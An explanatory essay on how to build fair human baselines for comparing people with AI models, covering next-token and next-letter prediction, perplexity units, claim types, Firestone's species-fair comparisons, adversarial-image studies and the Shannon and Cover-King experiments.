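# Building Fair Human Baselines for Tasks People Never Naturally Perform

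## What a human baseline is and why unfamiliar tasks distort it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, used by researchers as a reference for an AI model's score. If 40 nurses (the participants) answer a set of medical questions and get 71% right on average, 71% is the human baseline for any model that answers the same questions.

To build a human baseline, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. This is laborious but straightforward for reading-comprehension questions or maths problems, since people already know how to take such tests.

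Some tasks are unnatural, meaning that people do not practise them in ordinary life because of the unit, the answer format, the memory load or the amount of repetition. Language models, for example, acquire much of their ability by predicting the next fragment of a text billions of times, which nobody does for work or for fun. Nor do people ordinarily state thousands of probabilities in a row, or recall a 100,000-word document after one reading. Testing people and models under identical conditions is then not obviously fair, because those conditions suit the way a model works better than the way a person does.

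### Tokens, losses and perplexities

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. "Unhelpfulness", for example, might become "un", "help", "ful" and "ness". Next-token prediction is the task of guessing the next token from the ones before it. After "The cat sat on the", a sensible guess is "mat".

The simplest way to score such guesses is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's single best guess is right. Someone who guesses 100 tokens and gets 30 right has a top-1 accuracy of 30%. This measure counts only whether the right token was ranked first, so a predictor that ranked it second with a 40% chance gets the same zero as one that gave it no chance.

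Log loss takes the probabilities into account. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", take minus the logarithm, do the same for the other tokens and average. If "chocolate" had a probability of 1/4, it costs 2 bits; at 1/1,024 it costs 10. (Raschka uses natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 turns the result into bits.)

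Perplexity is two raised to the log loss in bits, and lower means better prediction. A log loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as guessing among eight equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure across developers and a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's published figures that its models' log loss on a held-out set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

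A perplexity means nothing without its unit, though, and experiments on people have not always used tokens. Bits per character gets round this by dividing the total loss on a text by its number of characters: a ten-character phrase that costs 20 bits comes to 2 bits per character. The conversion rests on an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019), that the total information in a text is the same however one cuts it up. So:

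bits per token = bits per character × characters per token

perplexity per token = 2^(bits per token)

A predictor that achieves 1.3 bits per character on text with 4.5 characters per token averages 1.3 × 4.5 = 5.85 bits per token, a perplexity of about 58. If the unit were a whole word with its space, at say 5.5 characters, the same predictions would have a perplexity of about 142. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists word-level and byte-level perplexity as separate metrics for this reason. Because perplexity grows exponentially with bits, an estimate of human ability that is off by 0.1 bits per character is off by more than a third in perplexity per token.

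The conversion is arithmetically exact, but it still favors some units over others. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested this with models that had learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over all tokens. These models should tie, but their scores in bits per byte (for plain English text, a byte is a character) differ, and on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. The same thing happens between letters and tokens. Guessing evenly among 26 letters and a space gives 4.75 bits per character, while guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens of 4.5 characters gives a better score of about 3.5, with no more knowledge of English.

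Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much, since one who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but tell people nothing about that particular day. Someone who knows a great deal about a subject can still give probabilities that are too high or too low.

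### Four sources of unnaturalness

People think in words, but tokenizers often split text in the middle of them. A participant who knows that the next word is "unhelpfulness" may still guess wrong because they don't know that the first token is "un". Scoring by token therefore tends to lower the human score for a reason that has little to do with language, though it is hard to say by how much. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and models guessed the next token of web pages. The gap shrank considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted. But that filter also removes many rare proper nouns, on which the models' wide knowledge may have given them an advantage, so the use of tokens may not account for all of the narrowing.

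The answer format is a heavier handicap. The tokenizer in that study has a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a model produces a probability for every entry at every step. No person can write down 50,000 probabilities. Researchers can settle for the single best guess, which throws information away, or ask for a few probabilities and reconstruct the rest. With the second method, the score also depends on calibration, and log loss penalizes poor calibration heavily. If a participant has good grounds to give a token 10% but says 1%, the loss when that token appears is 6.6 bits instead of 3.3, and an answer of 0% would make it infinite. So the format usually makes people look worse than their knowledge of the language warrants, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it probably explains part of the high perplexity they measured. The reconstruction can also err in the other direction. Theirs used a small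 sample of alternative tokens for each prompt, which understates the perplexity of any predictor, human or machine.

The amount people must remember during a task can also distort the baseline. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, keeps its representation of every earlier word available without decay, over windows of tens of thousands or even millions of words, whereas human readers forget. In experiments the paper reviews, models gave probabilities near one to the words of a repeated passage, while people predicted those words much less well. Removing a text before asking about it will therefore lower the human score, presumably more so for longer texts. Letting participants keep the text and search it raises the score again, but with unlimited time the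 result may measure patience more than memory. Long sessions also cause fatigue, which, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, researchers need not worry about when they run an algorithm through the same trials repeatedly.

Whether points lost to memory load distort a human baseline depends on what the study measures. People do forget things, so those losses belong in a baseline for memory, but researchers measuring comprehension should try to keep forgetting from affecting the scores.

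Lack of practice, the last of the four, also lowers the human score. Oh and Linzen put the language experience of a typical English-speaking child at no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, against as many as 15 trillion in the training of Meta's Llama 3, a ratio of 150,000 to one. All of that training was on the task being tested, which participants try for the first time on the day. Some of what the model gains from it is factual knowledge. Predicting the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", for example, requires having come across the fact and remembered it. The little evidence there is suggests that people don't improve quickly as they get used to the task. Seven participants in the study by Shlegeris and colleagues made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their top-1 accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%, around the average for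 all participants. Five hours is little compared with the years people put into chess or typing, so the study doesn't show how well a highly practised guesser could do.

All four usually put people at a disadvantage, so an uncorrected baseline tends to make the model look better by comparison. If people still outperform the model on an unnatural task, their handicap strengthens the result. If the model wins, the handicap could explain part of the margin, though if the margin is large, it may well not explain all of it. Some bad baselines overstate human performance instead. For example, an often-cited human perplexity of 12 came from a long extrapolation that Shlegeris and colleagues reject.

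### Performance and competence

A student fails to multiply 47 by 36 in her head, then immediately gets it right with pen and paper. Her performance (what she does in a given test) improved, but her competence (what she can do under suitable conditions) stayed the same. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use a case like this to show that a test can hide an ability by demanding something that isn't part of it. They are defending language models against unfair tests, but their argument applies equally well to people. Knowing where a tokenizer splits text and turning a hunch into a percentage are both extra demands of this kind.

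Removing the obstacles would not necessarily let people catch up. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone describes an attempt to test whether chimpanzees can learn language. Their failure to speak might have come only from the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because the difference remained after the obstacle was removed, it was much safer to conclude that the competence was missing. Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way, accommodating the constraints before interpreting any gap that remains.

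Most published baselines measure the performance of a particular group under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract reasoning puzzles, is unusually open about this. Its average scores describe how well crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tend to do for the pay offered. Higher pay for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader sample might have produced a different average. Whether any human can solve a given puzzle is a question about competence, and the answer should remain valid for longer.

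### The human half of a "superhuman" claim

Terms such as "superhuman" and "human-level" describe a model's score relative to a human score, but readers tend to look at only one of the two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts the best models' scores as a percentage of the human baseline on each test, so 105% means 5% better than people. If a model scores 84 and the human participants score 80, the model stands at 105%. If a better-paid or better-trained group had scored 88, the same model would stand at about 95% and be reported as below human level instead of above it.

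SuperGLUE is a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and by 2023 the best systems had passed the human score on six of them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores were obtained. On most of the tasks, they were based on 100 test items, in one case 3% of the items the systems had to answer. On another task the participants earned $3.60 an hour, which may be one reason they scored lower than the systems. Better participants might not have outscored the systems, but the human data were too weak to support the word "superhuman". These problems arose even though SuperGLUE tests ordinary reading and reasoning, without any of the difficulties of an unnatural task.

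Who the participants are matters as much as how they work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers, and call the result "human". A model can exceed the average of such a group and still fall short of many people outside it. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that current methods are not rigorous enough to measure such differences reliably.

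### The choices a study has to make

Anyone building a baseline faces seven decisions. They are best taken in this order, since each one narrows those after it.

1. The claim comes first. "The model predicts web text better than untrained adults do" and "no person could predict web text this well" call for different studies.
2. Next is the task format: letters, words or tokens, one guess or a set of probabilities, the text in view or out of sight.
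3. The people should match the group that the claim names. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about people in general and would be a poor choice for one about experts.
4. Pay covers both the hourly rate and any bonus for good answers. The rule for the bonus also affects whether participants report what they really believe.
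5. Training means instructions, worked examples, feedback and practice, along with a decision about whether people who do badly in practice may continue.
6. Time includes the limit per item, the length of a session and the breaks. For long documents it can decide the result almost alone.
7. The analysis needs settling before the data arrive: which average or percentile stands for "human", how to express the uncertainty, and whether people and model faced the same items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish the number of participants, how they recruited them, the time and resources they allowed, and any important difference between the human test and the model's.

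## Deciding what claim the comparison must support

Suppose a researcher plants 100 spelling mistakes in a long text. A model finds 90 of them, and volunteers working for ten minutes on an unfamiliar screen find an average of 70. The model did better on this test, but the scores don't establish that people can't find more than 70, that a publisher no longer needs proofreaders, or that the model looks for mistakes differently from the volunteers. Each of those claims would need a different baseline.

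### Four claims and the people they call for

The modest reading, a task claim, is that the model does the task better than people do in the form the researcher chose. To test it, the participants should be a fair sample of the group the claim is about, understand the instructions, and answer the same items as the model under the same scoring. They need no training if the claim is about untrained people. When Shlegeris and colleagues report that language models guess the next token of web text better than people do, they are making a task claim, however large the margin.

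An ability claim is the stronger claim that people lack the underlying ability, so no reasonable change to the test would let them catch up. An average is of little use here, because one person's success refutes "no human can do this". Researchers should recruit the most promising people available, give them long practice, good pay and a way of answering that suits them, and test the ability in more than one way. Failure still wouldn't prove that the ability is missing, but it is stronger evidence once the obvious obstacles are gone, as with the chimpanzee and sign language.

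A replacement claim is that an employer could use the model in place of people. The baseline should come from people who do the job now, with their usual tools, deadlines and colleagues. The model should run as the employer would run it, and the comparison should include the cost of checking its output. How closely the test resembles the job matters far more than whether the people and the model worked under the same conditions.

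Finally, a likeness claim is that the model works as people do, for instance by relying on the same features of a picture. Testing it requires ordinary members of the relevant population rather than top performers. Scores are a poor guide, since two students can both get 70% in an exam without sharing a single mistake. Researchers have to compare which items the model and the people get wrong, and how their answers shift when the material changes. A high score can even be evidence against likeness. Oh and Linzen argue that recent language models have become worse models of human reading because they predict words too well.

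### Firestone's argument for species-fair comparison

Firestone is mainly concerned with likeness. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, such as calling an overturned school bus a snowplow, and many researchers have inferred that machines see in a fundamentally different way. Firestone objects that behavior can differ for superficial reasons, and points to research on infants. Babies let go of their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in psychologists' puppet shows they stare longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. They seem to know about falling already, and may drop their toys only because their motor control is poor.

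Machines and people also work under different constraints. Firestone suggests three ways to find out whether those constraints explain a difference in behavior.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the machine human limits. Human sight is sharp only in the middle of the visual field, while a classifier may receive every part of a digital image equally sharply. If blurring the machine's input makes its errors more like human errors, some of the difference came from the limits of human eyesight rather than from how people think. Similarly, game-playing systems often have a constant view of the whole map and reaction times that no person can match, which may partly explain their strange strategies.

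Another approach is to place the same limits on humans as on machines. A person who sees an odd pattern of black and white bars can describe it that way, but a classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, and "crossword puzzle" may be the least bad one.

The third is to align the task, which can mean giving each side different material. Psychologists who study reward use water for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults, because the same reward would not motivate all three. In vision, Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually, which looked like a basic difference, but the patches had come from experiments on people. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*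 (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network's accuracy also dropped sharply when the patches suited the network. People and the network still needed different patches, so they evidently rely on different features, though Firestone considers that a shallower difference than the one Ullman and colleagues had proposed.

Some differences remain under this treatment. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Blurry eyesight can't explain why people did better, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and nobody had tailored the shapes to human viewers.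 Firestone therefore accepts this as a real difference between people and those networks, though it needn't hold for other network designs. Funke and colleagues conclude that such tasks may not require feedback connections, which the brain has and these networks lack, although some researchers had suggested they do.

Firestone doesn't expect every study to apply all three methods, and would accept a good argument that a constraint doesn't matter instead of an experiment that removes it.

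### A test on adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture designed to make a classifier go wrong, often by adding a faint pattern to an ordinary photograph. The classifier may label a bus as an ostrich even though a person still sees a bus. Such images were popular evidence that machine vision is fundamentally unlike human vision, and two groups have used them to test whether people would err in the same direction under machine-like conditions.

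Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, limited both the networks and the people. They designed their patterns to fool ten networks, each behind a layer that imitated the blur of the human retina. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". This short exposure leaves the brain little time for feedback, which probably makes its processing more like a network's single forward pass. It also causes some errors on unaltered pictures, which makes small effects visible.

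The pattern might have just made the pictures harder to see. To check this, the researchers also added the same pattern upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its fit with the picture. Flipped patterns changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the originals succeeded on 57% to 89%. Participants made more mistakes with the original patterns than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, but borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither answer was correct, such as when an airplane carried a pattern pointing toward "dog". People chose the class that the pattern pointed to more often than chance. However, the pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

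*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by a team that included several of the same researchers, found a weakness in this design. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they made slightly more errors with the original patterns than with the flipped ones (13.5% against 8.9%), so some of the earlier effect may have come from patterns covering important parts of the picture. In the new experiments, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, without a time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Their choices matched the machine's roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but they are far from working alike, because the patterns largely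 determine the network's decision and only slightly affect a person's.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, placed limits only on the human participants. They took 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had confidently labeled as "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on, and asked online participants to guess which label the machine had given. Participants chose the machine's label over a random one from the set 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. The figure was 90% when the instructions didn't mention the machine and asked only "What is this?"

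The agreement is weaker than that sounds because of how the study counted it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalyzed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). With 48 labels, chance is one match in 48 images. The study therefore counted participants with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. Someone choosing blindly gets two or more matches about 26% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time, so 45% of such participants would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half.

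Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random wrong answers with competing ones. The network had labelled one image, a bright orange curve, "volcano". People can easily guess that label when the alternatives are random, so the new list also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels.

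Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this. In one version, they asked people to choose between the machine's first and second choices, and people still tended to prefer the first. But a network that is 99% sure of its answer has no serious second choice, so its second choice may not be the hardest alternative for a person. They also doubted that participants truly recognized most of the objects. Their experiments do show that the description of such images in an earlier paper, "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", was too strong. But they are weak evidence that people and networks classify images in the same way, because much of the agreement came from the list of answers.

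### The dispute over hidden human ability

Shlegeris and colleagues first described their next-token experiment in a 2022 forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. Participants did worse than even small language models, and commenters argued at length over whether the guessing game had measured people's ability to predict text at all.

One commenter objected that the game didn't come close to measuring how well the brain predicts text. On this view, the brain learns largely by predicting its own sensory input, and its language areas probably already compute something like next-word probabilities. The game doesn't read these out directly. Instead, the player has to read a snippet, reason about it consciously, turn the result into an answer and move a mouse, with hardly any practice at doing all this together. If GPT-3 were installed in a robot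 with a camera and had to play the same game on a screen, it would fail without a lot of extra training, but nobody would conclude that GPT-3 is bad at predicting text.

The objector also proposed another way to estimate human perplexity. If skills such as reading, writing and maths come from prediction, researchers could measure people on those skills, find the perplexity at which a model matches them, and use that as the human estimate.

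A defender of the result called the objection a "fully general counterargument to any human-vs.-AI comparison". The Go program AlphaGo would also have struggled if it had needed a camera to see the board and a robot arm to move the stones, yet everyone accepts it as superhuman at Go. The brain may contain circuits that predict text as well as a language model, though nobody has proved it. As long as players can't use those circuits, people are still worse at the game. Another defender wanted the result "taken at face value" because an ability that people can't access doesn't improve their performance.

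The objector answered that Go players have spent years learning the game, and someone else in the thread added that AlphaGo's human opponents are also the best of a large population. This seems a good reply, because every comparison between people and machines involves differences in interface, but Go champions have mastered theirs and the token guessers hadn't. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the result in Go, though it does apply to almost any unnatural task.

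Another argument against the objector was that the hidden ability may not exist. Predicting text depends partly on things that matter in life, such as what the writer means and what mood they are in, and partly on things that don't, such as whether this particular writer would put "began" or "started". An adult could be much better than GPT-3 at judging meaning and mood but much worse at predicting word choice. Since perplexity gives a lot of weight to word choice, there might be no circuit in the brain that could match GPT-3's score. The objector replied that a learning system can't easily tell in advance which details will be useful, so it has reason to learn them all, but granted that perplexity might not be the best measure. The word-choice argument also undermines the proposal to infer perplexity from other skills, because, as one critic in the thread put it, there are ways to do maths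 other than being ridiculously good at predicting internet text.

The task claim still holds. The objector is really denying that anyone should care about it, and the Go reply is a good answer to that. The objection is more serious for the ability claim. The Go reply doesn't help there, because it allows that the hidden circuits might exist. The word-choice argument does support the ability claim, but only as a plausible guess. The post moves from the task claim to the ability claim when it tells researchers to expect their models to have a lot of knowledge about text that the researchers lack. A poor score in the game doesn't show that by itself, because players had the handicap of guessing in tokens.

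Neither side's argument supports a replacement claim, and both sides agreed that next-token prediction has no practical value of its own. One commenter compared it to training a tennis robot to imitate experts. Most people would say the robot had reached human level when it played as well as a person, not when it could predict an expert's next muscle movement. For the likeness claim, the objection means that low human scores in the game are poor evidence that people and models use different inner processes. But if the word-choice argument is right, people and models have learned rather different things from text, which counts against the likeness claim.

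Reading times have since provided evidence on the ability claim without requiring anyone to guess. People read predictable words faster, and researchers can measure this by tracking eye movements or by revealing a text one word per keystroke. Oh and Linzen describe how, in earlier studies, language models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, because the strongest models assigned words higher probabilities than readers apparently did. Proper names were a clear case, and no training with a mouse would teach someone a name they have never come across. The average reader is therefore unlikely to have a hidden ability to predict text as well as a current model. But reading time is an indirect measure, and results from ordinary readers don't show what the best-informed person could do after months of practice.

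### Identical conditions and equivalent conditions

Conditions are identical if both sides get the same material, instructions, time and answer format. They are equivalent if both sides get an equally good chance to show the ability in question. The distinction rarely matters when two groups of similar people take an exam, but it often matters when a person is compared with a language model. For example, making both predict tokens treats them identically, but asking the person to predict whole words comes closer to equivalence.

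Humans and models can't be tested under completely identical conditions. The objector in the forum pointed out that the language models would have scored zero on the game the participants played, because they can't see a screen or click on anything. The models were given the text directly, an accommodation so customary that it is easy to overlook. Human participants deserve accommodations too, at least when the claim is about ability.

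Equivalence also poses a problem because researchers have to judge what is part of the ability and what only interferes with it. If they are too generous, they give away part of the answer, as the list of random labels did for the orange curve. They may also overestimate what people can do without help. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". The remedy is to test real people on the actual interface. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* recommends this even for virtual versions of tasks that children and some animals can solve in the laboratory, because the controls or the look of the objects may make the virtual versions much harder.

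A sensible compromise is to write down beforehand what the ability includes, keep that part identical for people and the model, and adapt the rest to each. If there is money for a second group of participants, they can work under the literal conditions. In the proofreading example, suppose volunteers find 85 mistakes on paper and 70 on the unfamiliar screen. The model still does better than volunteers on the screen, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 5 when they work on paper.

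| Claim | Participants | Conditions | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the model does this task better than people do | A fair sample of the group in the claim | Same items, scoring and time limit; clear instructions; training only if the claim mentions it | A higher score for the model, reported together with the group and the format |
| Ability: people lack the underlying ability | The most promising people available, after long practice | The format, time and pay that bring out their best, with at least one alternative format | Nobody comes close, and neither more practice nor an easier format helps |
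| Replacement: the model could do this work instead of people | People who do the work now | Their usual tools and deadlines; the model as an employer would run it | Equally good output on real samples of the work, at an acceptable cost including checks |
| Likeness: the model works as people do | Ordinary members of the population in question | Similar limits on perception, memory and answer options, which researchers then vary one at a time | Similar errors on the same items, and similar reactions to changes in material and answer options |

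## Measuring how well people predict the next letter

Predicting letters is much easier for people than predicting tokens. Without capitals and punctuation, written English has only 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), so participants can work through all of them if necessary. They also don't need to know where a tokenizer splits words. Researchers have measured people on this task since 1951, some by counting guesses and others by taking bets. Both methods give a result in bits per character, which can be compared with a language model's, but they treat participants' calibration very differently.

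### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient possible code would need. If every letter were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits. Using tables of letter frequencies lowers the estimate to 4.03, using pairs lowers it to 3.32, and using triples lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, but English speakers know a great deal about which letter is likely to come next, so he used their knowledge instead in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951).

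The participant sees the text so far and guesses the next letter, trying again until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one run of 102 symbols, the participant got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and another 8 took more than five guesses. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

To explain why these counts are enough, Shannon imagined that the participant had a twin who would make exactly the same guesses in the same order. The twin could recover the whole text from the list of counts, writing down their own third guess wherever the list has a "3". The list therefore contains as much information as the text, but it is far easier to analyze because it consists mostly of ones.

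Let qᵢ be the share of letters that the participant gets right on guess number i. Shannon showed that the entropy lies between two bounds:

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

where both sums run from 1 to 27. Suppose someone is right on the first guess 80% of the time, on the second 10% and on the third 10%. The upper bound is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92 bits. In the lower bound, the first term vanishes because log₂ 1 is zero and the second because q₂ and q₃ are equal. That leaves 3 × 0.1 × 1.585, or about 0.48 bits.

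The bounds differ because people with different patterns of uncertainty can produce the same counts. One participant might be equally uncertain at every letter, with an 80% favorite and two alternatives at 10% each, which comes to 0.92 bits per letter. Another might be certain about 70% of the letters and consider three options equally likely on the rest, which averages 0.48 bits per letter. Both would be right on the first guess 80% of the time. Real readers fall between the two, since they are surer in the middle of a word than at its beginning.

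To see where the true value falls between the bounds, Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, had a text-compression program play the game, since he could calculate its log loss directly. On his longest text, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits and the true value was 2.06, a little over 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. The fraction was higher when the program had less text to learn from. Mahoney supposed that it would be below 60% for natural language, which would put Shannon's result at around 1 bit or less. This is only an analogy from a program that modeled letters but not words.

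The upper bound is also more favorable to people than it looks. It equals the log loss of a hypothetical forecaster who takes the participant's guesses in order and sets each guess's probability to the share of guesses at that position that turned out to be correct, such as 80% for every first guess and 10% for every second guess. Participants never state a probability, so poor calibration doesn't raise the bound, and a badly calibrated person's own log loss could be higher. A researcher who has only guess counts from people should therefore score the model by its guess counts too, as Mahoney did with his program.

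### What Shannon measured, and on whom

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random 15-letter passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The participant could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. In a further test, the participant knew the preceding 100 letters. The first guess was then right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

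These numbers are less certain than their fame suggests. In theory the bounds should not rise as the participant sees more text, but Shannon's upper bound rose from 1.7 bits for the fourteenth letter to 2.1 for the fifteenth, which he attributed to sampling error. He also smoothed the counts before using them. Mahoney recalculated the upper bound for the 100-letter test and got 1.24 bits from the raw counts and 1.43 after his own smoothing. At 4.5 characters per token, that difference changes the perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Shannon proved the lower bound only for a predictor who always guesses in the best possible order. He argued from rough calculations that it also holds for people, but later studies mostly rely on the upper bound.

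Accounts of who did the guessing differ. *Entropy of English text* (Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts, 1998) states that Shannon's only subject was his wife. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) repeats this, citing the 1998 paper, and *Experiments on predictability of word in context* (Manin, 2006) refers to the participant as "her". Shannon's paper mentions only an unnamed "subject". It thanks Mary Shannon and a colleague, B. M. Oliver, for help with the experimental work, which could mean guessing letters or recording someone else's guesses. The story may well be true, but the paper doesn't confirm it. Either way, the most quoted human score in the field seems to come from one person with a dictionary, or at most very few people.

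### Betting on the next letter

The guessing game records which letter a person thinks is most likely, but not how much more likely they think it is than the others. Cover and King (1978) tried to measure this by having people bet. For each letter, participants divided all their capital among the 27 symbols. They got back 27 times what they had bet on the correct symbol and lost the rest.

Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, explain why the final capital is all the experimenter needs. A participant who has put a share b of their capital on the correct letter multiplies the capital by 27 × b. Starting from 1, the capital after n letters is:

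S = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

Taking logarithms, dividing by n and rearranging gives:

−(1/n) × Σ log₂ bₖ = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S

The left side is the log loss of the bets. Someone who spreads the money evenly gets back what they staked each time, so S stays at 1 and the log loss is 4.75 bits. Someone with a log loss of 1.3 bits over 75 letters multiplies their capital by about 10⁷⁸, so the experiment has to use imaginary money.

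Calibration matters a great deal in the betting game. The expected log loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty that depends on how far the bets are from the true probabilities, and the penalty is zero only if they match. Suppose one letter has a 98% chance of coming next and the other 26 symbols share the remaining 2% equally. A bettor who matches these odds loses 0.24 bits on average. A more cautious bettor, who puts 1% on each unlikely symbol and the remaining 74% on the likely letter, loses 0.56 bits. In Shannon's game both would make the same first guess. Mahoney thinks that people do bet too much on unlikely letters, because of the same tendency that makes lotteries and insurance popular, and that the betting game therefore overestimates entropy.

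Betting too boldly is even worse, because putting everything on the favorite gives the highest expected capital for that round but leaves the participant with nothing, and an infinite log loss, after the first miss. Participants need to understand that their score depends on the logarithm of their capital, which is a proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest probabilities). As Manin points out, it isn't obvious that people bet optimally.

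Cover and King's first experiment used 75 letters from the same Jefferson biography. The 12 participants, students and professors at Stanford, spent an average of five hours each on the letters. Their scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character and averaged 1.59. At 4.5 characters per token, the best bettor's perplexity would be about 56 and the worst bettor's about 375.

Cover and Thomas give the result of this experiment as 1.34 bits per letter. This figure comes from averaging the twelve participants' capital, which depends almost entirely on the winner, so it isn't a typical score. Even if the other eleven had finished with nothing, the average would have been a twelfth of the winner's capital. Over 75 letters, dividing the capital by twelve raises the estimate by only 0.05 bits per letter, from the winner's 1.29 to 1.34. Combining the participants' bets into a weighted average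 gave 1.25 bits, lower than any of the twelve achieved alone.

### How much the people and the text matter

Moradi and colleagues tested how much the result depends on who guesses and what they read. Eight educated participants, four men and four women, saw 31 letters of a passage and guessed the next one. They did this for 100 passages from each of four books: a novel, a textbook on signal processing, the children's book *101 Dalmatians* and a US government aviation handbook. The upper bounds ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits per character. On the textbook alone, they ranged from 1.62 to 2.28 across participants. For seven of the eight people, the textbook was the most predictable book, ahead of even the children's book.

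| Study | Participants | Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Unnamed, probably one | Jefferson biography, 100 letters known | Guessing | 0.6 (lower bound) to 1.3 (upper bound) |
| Cover and King | 12 | Jefferson biography, 75 letters | Betting | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| Cover and King | 2 | Popular psychology book, 220 letters | Betting | 1.26 and 1.30 |
| Moradi and colleagues | 8 | Four books, 31 letters known | Guessing | 1.62 to 3.00 (upper bounds) |
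| Ren and colleagues | 683 | Newspaper sentences | Guessing | 1.41 for all sessions, 1.22 for the best 1,000 (upper bounds) |

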